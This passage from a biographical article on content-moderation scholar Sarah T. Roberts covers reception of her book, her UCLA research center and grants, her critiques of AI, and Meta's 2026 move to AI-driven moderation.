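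More disclosure by companies would help, but Roberts's definition of a commercial content moderator also makes these workers hard to count, because it covers both a person who judges a few images a week on Amazon Mechanical Turk and a full-time contractor at Facebook. The total depends on whether one counts people, which gives the two equal weight, or full-time jobs, which nearly leaves out the first. In *Everything in Moderation*, an essay on novels and films about moderators, Kelley still cites Nigam's estimate and adds that the exact number is hard to confirm.

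### What reviewers praised and disputed

Most reviewers admired the book, but they differed about what moderators had in common. Gerrard pointed to poor mental health, which she called perhaps the book's most significant revelation. She also noted the lack of studies on long-term effects and praised Roberts for never asking anyone to describe their worst experience. Jacobin's review emphasized insecure work, falling wages and rising quotas, which some workers considered the worst part of the job. The Manila interviews support Jacobin's emphasis, since Pineda and his colleagues complained about speed and lost jobs, while the MegaTech interviews are closer to Gerrard's.

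Akgul found the book's economic explanation convincing but overstated one of its claims. Akgul wrote in the review that decisions about violent videos from the Arab Spring usually depend on American foreign policy. Roberts had suggested only that such decisions might support American policy, and her interviews at MegaTech did not establish the reason for them.

John Naughton called the book "remarkable" in *The dark underbelly of social media*, which introduced his *Observer* review on his website. He described the internet as a mirror of human nature, with all its cruelty. Roberts later told UCLA that social media was "more than a mirror" and compared it to a magnifying glass, which can enlarge a small issue or start a fire. Her account gives platforms more responsibility, because they choose what to keep and profit from the attention it attracts. Naughton also wrote of an industry built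 on human exploitation. Roberts agreed that exploitation was part of the story but considered it "inadequate as the whole tale", since moderators also took pride and found meaning in their work.

The harshest criticism came from David Wineberg, a reader on the book site LibraryThing. He considered the descriptions of Manila and Silicon Valley padding, dismissed Roberts's "five or six interviews" and complained that she recommended nothing except more studies. Roberts in fact interviewed twelve people, five in Manila and seven earlier, though that is still a small number. His complaint about recommendations has some merit, since Gerrard, who was far more sympathetic, also described the book as closing with questions. The practical proposals Roberts made to her audience in person address that complaint better than the book does.

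Gerrard credited the research behind the book with informing company policies, investigative journalism and lawsuits by moderators. Roberts more modestly called academic research one influence alongside journalism and advocacy. Hanna Bervoets recommended Roberts's work at the end of *We Had to Remove This Post*, her novel about moderators, which appeared in Dutch in 2021 and in English in 2022.

### Later editions and a joint article

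La Découverte published a French translation, *Derrière les écrans*, in October 2020. Roberts said it appeared while French legislators were considering several measures on social media, often with little idea of what it would take to carry them out. She thought knowing how moderators worked would help people understand what users saw.

The COVID-19 pandemic made the absence of content moderators noticeable. Many could not go to their offices, and companies worried about privacy if they worked from home. Facebook and Twitter told users who reported a post to expect delays. Roberts compared moderators to sanitation workers, whom a city notices when they go on strike and garbage piles up. With fewer people to check them, automated systems also removed more acceptable posts by mistake.

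In late 2020 Roberts planned to revise the book's introduction for a paperback the following spring, to take account of the pandemic, greater awareness of inequality and the American presidential election. The paperback came out later, with a new preface. Wordery, a British bookseller, gives its publication date as November 2, 2021, the Portobello Bookshop gives November 23, and UCLA gives early 2022. Booksellers list 292 pages for the paperback and 280 for the hardback, so the preface was probably short and the rest of the book largely unchanged. A Mandarin edition followed in early 2023.

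Roberts also wrote "Expanding the debate about content moderation: scholarly research agendas for the coming policy debates" with other researchers for *Internet Policy Review*, a journal on internet regulation. The subtitle indicates a wider subject than the working conditions she had first studied. She had already suggested one topic for such an agenda at the Council on Foreign Relations, where she said that her own research was limited to the American context and that the field needed comparisons with other countries. A new doctoral student was coming to UCLA to compare moderation in China and the United States.

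## Research center, industry work and views on AI, 2019 to 2026

### The Center for Critical Internet Inquiry

At UCLA, Roberts worked again with Safiya Noble, a fellow student from Cameron McCarthy's seminar at Illinois. Noble is best known for *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), a book on racist and sexist results in commercial search engines. She and Roberts founded the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry (C2i2), which studies how the internet affects communities, democracy and people's well-being.

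By November 2019, the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism, had included C2i2 in a $3.5 million investment in research on internet governance and policy, Roberts and Noble (2019) wrote in *FPO Initiative*. In August 2020 the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, awarded the center $2.9 million to establish the Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power, a research hub led by Roberts and Noble, MyNewsLA (2020) reported. The center was one of several recipients Minderoo chose for an international network of scholars.

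In January 2021 UCLA announced a gift from the Archewell Foundation, the charity of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, for research on how internet technologies harm vulnerable communities. The foundation's *Investing in a Better World Online* later described a continuing partnership that included work on digital civil rights. The Ford Foundation gave the center $400,000 for general costs over two years from October 2021.

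The center spent some of its money on graduate students. The Luce Foundation, which paid for the first group of fellows, says members of that group went on to postdoctoral posts at Stanford and Michigan. This is the most concrete result of the center's work, although the same description includes a request for further funding and naturally presents the fellows as a success. The founders also kept writing together. Critical Race Digital Studies' *Safiya Umoja Noble* lists a 2023 article with two other scholars in a library studies journal and a 2024 chapter with three others in a handbook on children and digital media.

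Roberts and Noble, the two founders, co-directed the center in 2020. By October 2026, UCLA was describing Roberts as the center's faculty director, while Noble directed a separate UCLA center on race and digital justice.

### The National Science Foundation project

Roberts also joined a $1.5 million project with Yvette Wohn of the New Jersey Institute of Technology and Libby Hemphill of the University of Michigan to study how moderators make decisions and what would help them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it through a program on the future of work. Roberts's website announced the award in *Wohn, Hemphill and Roberts win NSF grant to study content moderation*.

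Wohn told NJIT that the team wanted to build tools that let moderators handle more at once, to reduce their stress and emotional fatigue, and to present AI output in a form they could understand. Michigan would develop the software. UCLA would learn from professional moderators, Wohn's students would work with volunteers, and Wohn's colleague Aritra Dasgupta would design the visual displays. NJIT received $849,024, which left about $650,000 for the other two universities. Most of the money was for doctoral students' tuition and stipends.

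The universities disagree about who led the project. NJIT names Wohn as principal investigator, while UCLA gave Roberts the same title in 2021. Both may be right, since universities that collaborate on a federal grant often hold separate awards, each with its own principal investigator. NJIT had the largest share of the money, and Roberts listed Wohn first in her own announcement.

One of the project's experiments tested whether showing moderators pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would reduce their stress. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts. The pictures did little to offset the strain, and people who had moderated for longer had stronger negative experiences. The latter finding fits Roberts's concern that harm builds up over the years, and it comes from a much larger group than her twelve interviewees. But the experiment compared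 different people at one time, whereas in 2014 she had called for research that followed the same workers. Invented text is also probably easier to bear than real video.

Much of the other published work concerns volunteer moderators on Twitch, a live-streaming site. In one study, researchers interviewed 40 of them about how they divided tasks and wrote rules together. In another, 19 moderators described how much thought went into deciding to ignore a provocation, which looks from outside like doing nothing. A study closer to UCLA's part of the project used Facebook moderators' stories to examine how they judged racist posts, and found that factors besides ideology also shaped their decisions. Roberts's "Dirty Work" had explained such decisions mainly through company policy and profit. This study also considers the circumstances of the person applying the policy.

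### Tenure, Twitter and the courts

In 2020 Roberts became an associate professor, a rank that normally comes with tenure. UCLA still called her an assistant professor on March 25 but had changed her title by July 16. That December she joined Sigma Xi, a scientific research honor society.

According to UCLA, she worked for Twitter as a staff researcher in 2022. UCLA does not say what she studied there or for how long. The job put her inside a platform company after years of learning about such companies largely from contractors. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and later renamed it X. In August 2024 Roberts discussed his control of the site and his political influence in the POLITICO Tech podcast episode *‘He's flailing right now’*, which introduced her as a former Twitter researcher.

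UCLA also reports that she has been an expert witness in several legal disputes worldwide, but names none of them.

### Escaping Earth and hiding the workers

Two publications from these years extended her argument beyond moderation. In *Left Behind* (2019), an essay for the online journal *b2o*, Roberts and the media scholar Mél Hogan examined technologists' interest in leaving the planet. The title recalls a series of bestselling Christian novels about the end of the world, and the essay opens with those novels and with "preppers", people who prepare for society's collapse.

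Roberts and Hogan's examples in *Left Behind* are Musk's rocket company SpaceX, a control room at the National Security Agency, Apple's "Spaceship" headquarters, and two experiments in living apart from the outside world. Biosphere 2 is a sealed ecosystem under glass in Arizona, and HI-SEAS is a mock Mars base in Hawaii. According to the abstract, these projects are presented as concerned with escape, in a way that plays down the lasting damage from resource extraction, environmental destruction and war that people would be escaping. Roberts and Hogan trace the projects to technological nihilism and to accelerationism, the belief that society should speed up technological change.

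SpaceX supports the argument best, because Musk openly wants to settle Mars. Apple's spaceship-like headquarters is an office building, so it shows a shared taste in imagery more than a shared plan. The essay continues a theme from "Digital Refuse", in which Roberts also asked who lives with the damage the technology industry leaves behind.

"Your AI Is a Human" returned to the subject of labor. The chapter appeared in *Your Computer Is on Fire*, edited by Mullaney, Peters and colleagues (2021), in a part called "Nothing Is Virtual". *Humans Make the Calls* (2024), a post on an Emory University class blog, summarizes the chapter as saying that the public imagines AI as a machine becoming human and overlooks the people already inside the system. Their input gives the software the patterns it uses to make predictions, and human workers then comb through millions of items to remove unsuitable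 material or improve the results.

Roberts wanted people to recognize this human contribution and hold it accountable. She thought it was dangerous for companies and the public to overstate the benefits of machine learning. The blog post applies her argument to ChatGPT, an example that must be the student's own because OpenAI released the chatbot 20 months after the book came out.

The argument connects two groups of workers whom companies usually keep apart. When a moderator removes a violent picture, the decision protects users and can also become an example that trains software to recognize such pictures. If the software later does the moderator's job, it still depends on that earlier work. It may need fewer people in the future, however, because one person's decisions can train a system that reviews far more than that person could.

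Roberts also wrote the foreword to the English translation of *Waiting for Robots*, Antonio Casilli's book on the hidden human labor behind automation. At the Oxford Internet Institute she had worked with Gina Neff on AI and employment.

### From automated moderation to data centers

Roberts's public statements on AI began with content moderation. In 2019 she discussed her book in a Verge interview titled *Why AI can’t fix content moderation*. In July 2020, after the pandemic had sent many moderators home, she joined a webinar on whether algorithms could handle the volume of false information about the virus. UCLA called the algorithms "imperfect" in its headline. An undated Headgum podcast, *A.I. Doesn’t Run the Internet; Exploited Humans Do, with Sarah T. Roberts*, described AI as an "oversold fantasy" and contrasted it with the people who moderate users' feeds.

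Roberts set out her views on generative AI most fully in *The “Lie Factory”* (Fung, 2023), an interview for a UCLA magazine in which she called ChatGPT "a big lie factory". She had become interested in chatbots when people proposed them as moderation tools. Before ChatGPT was widely used, she asked it for important academic works on moderation. It first listed a book by a colleague, but she did not recognize about 90 percent of the references that followed. One author who kept appearing had the surname Roberts but a different first initial. She looked up one article, for which the chatbot had given a volume, issue and page numbers, and found that it did not exist.

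Her test was a fair warning about an early chatbot, especially because only a specialist would have noticed the mistakes so quickly, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. Her objection to how companies present such systems depends less on the version. She told Fung that the systems appeared neutral, although people had chosen their data and design, and that this apparent neutrality gave the public a false sense of their reliability.

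Roberts expected AI to make work cheaper more than to eliminate it. She said companies would accept invented references and dull writing if a machine could "pretty much replace" a person at lower cost. She welcomed uses such as cancer research, but thought the whole world had become the "beta tester" for products that needed longer trials. She said regulators should act even if no one could get it right, and wanted them to slow releases enough to allow more evaluation. She credited the European Union with at least trying.

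By 2025 she was connecting hidden labor with the politics of company owners. In *The Hidden Humans Behind Artificial Intelligence, and the Sociopathology of Elon Musk*, an episode of the podcast Speaking Out of Place, she and the host discussed the poorly paid workers who sort the images, words and data that companies then feed into AI systems. They also discussed executives who direct AI to promote their brands. They ended with DOGE, Musk's project to cut the federal government, which the host's summary links to a "tech rapture" that disdains democracy. "Left Behind" opens with a similar religious image.

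Her most recent long interview is UCLA's *Midterms, AI and the battle for digital control*, from October 28, 2026, shortly before the congressional elections. Asked how AI was affecting voters, Roberts talked about data centers, the large computing sites that run AI. She said people of opposing parties were filling city council meetings to resist them because of their noise, electricity use and demand for resources, and because residents did not believe the promises of jobs. She suggested that a "savvy candidate" might take up the issue. Her answer treats AI as a local environmental issue, which fits her earlier interest in electronic waste.

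Roberts advised voters to be more discerning about political material and blamed the number of unfounded claims on weaker fact-checking and poorer tracing of campaign money. She said social media companies were "far from neutral" because they had much to gain or lose from elections and unequaled power to restrict or amplify what people saw. She also criticized Section 230, the 1996 American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. She was more cautious about keeping children off platforms, noting others' concern that age checks would add intrusive technology without easily solving the problem.

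Roberts has made no known statement on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on catastrophic risk from AI. Fung's article mentions the 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives on the "risk of extinction" as background to the interview, but includes no comment on it from Roberts.

### Does most screening still need people?

In 2014 Roberts judged that most user-generated content still needed a human reviewer. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is now the most important test of that view. In March 2026 it announced that it was introducing more advanced AI to moderate its apps. By June AI was doing half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta's plan was narrower than that headline suggests. It wanted AI to take over more than 90 percent of the review workload for specific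 kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which drew on a *Financial Times* report.

Even so, half the workload makes the 2014 judgment out of date as a description of Meta. The company also argues that the change improves results. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes its statement that in recent tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations.

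Meta employees gave *The Guardian* a much worse account in November. They said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed. Users also found it harder to reach someone who could fix a mistake. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Both accounts can be accurate. Meta reported an average, which could improve while decisions in less common languages got worse, and fewer staff would make the remaining mistakes harder to correct.

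Roberts had given Fung an example of the kind of decision she would leave to people. Software looking for images harmful to children might detect a child, blood and distress in a video and delete it, although someone in a war zone had posted it to expose an atrocity. Newer systems can also consider the words around a video, so they are better equipped for this case than software that only recognizes what is in the picture. They still make a similar mistake with text. Tech Policy Press reported that Kristina Gligoric, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, found that language models, including the latest commercial ones, confused hateful speech with replies that quoted it to argue against it, usually in at least 15 to 20 percent of cases. That error rate is serious for people who oppose racism online. However, the models got most of these cases right, and without a human score on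 the same test, the finding does not establish that people would do better.

The strongest case for automation comes from Roberts's own research, since software, unlike a human moderator, cannot suffer from watching a killing. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part series for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), York and McSherry (2026) accept that platforms will keep using automation. EFF calls sparing human moderators the main benefit of automation, but considers failures over language, culture and context a predictable result of using it at this scale. In the second part, York and McSherry ask for accountability to keep pace. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced research on the same problem in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

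Before Meta's latest changes, Roberts told Fung that machines are good at tasks such as detecting spam, but that "a completely computational solution is a bad idea" and people should judge the most difficult material. This would spare many moderators repetitive work, but those who remained would see a higher proportion of the worst cases. Her work on data labor raises a further difficulty, because someone may have to look at disturbing material to train the software. Automation could still reduce the total harm if far fewer people had to view such material, but determining this would require counting the data workers as well as the jobs lost at Meta.

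Some workers would also lose a job they value. Bloomberg's *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It’s Bad at the Job* (2025) describes a moderator who chose the work after seeing videos of attacks by the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, because he wanted to spare others from seeing such videos. Roberts had found similar pride among the people she interviewed.

Her argument about responsibility has held up better than her estimate of what software could do. *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes a report from *The Guardian* in which a source said that AI offered "plausible deniability", the phrase Roberts had used about contractors. The report described sudden restrictions on political accounts, including those of supporters of Brazil's president during the election. Meta replied that most of the Brazilian removals followed court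 orders or electoral rules. If so, they are poor evidence of political bias by the company, but users who cannot tell whether a court, an employee or a program removed an account face the same difficulty Roberts described in "Digital Detritus".

### Present position

UCLA's faculty pages list Roberts as a professor of Gender Studies, Information Studies and Labor Studies. The October 2026 interview lists digital humanities instead of labor studies. She was still an associate professor in fall 2023, when Fung interviewed her, and the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an international scholarly society, gives the same rank in its *2023-2025 Executive Committee*. The podcast about Musk's DOGE project, which dates from late 2024 at the earliest, describes her as a full professor, so she was probably promoted in 2024 or 2025.

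Roberts has been president of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) since October 2025, and her term runs until 2027. Members elected her vice president in 2023, a post that leads to the presidency two years later, according to AoIR's *Election Results* (2025).

UCLA still calls her a research associate of the Oxford Internet Institute, and AoIR's *2025-2027 Executive Committee* repeats this in an almost identical biography. The institute, which is the better authority on its own appointments, lists her as a former research associate who held the post from October 2020 to February 2022. UCLA's biography mentions a second book in progress but gives no title or publication date.
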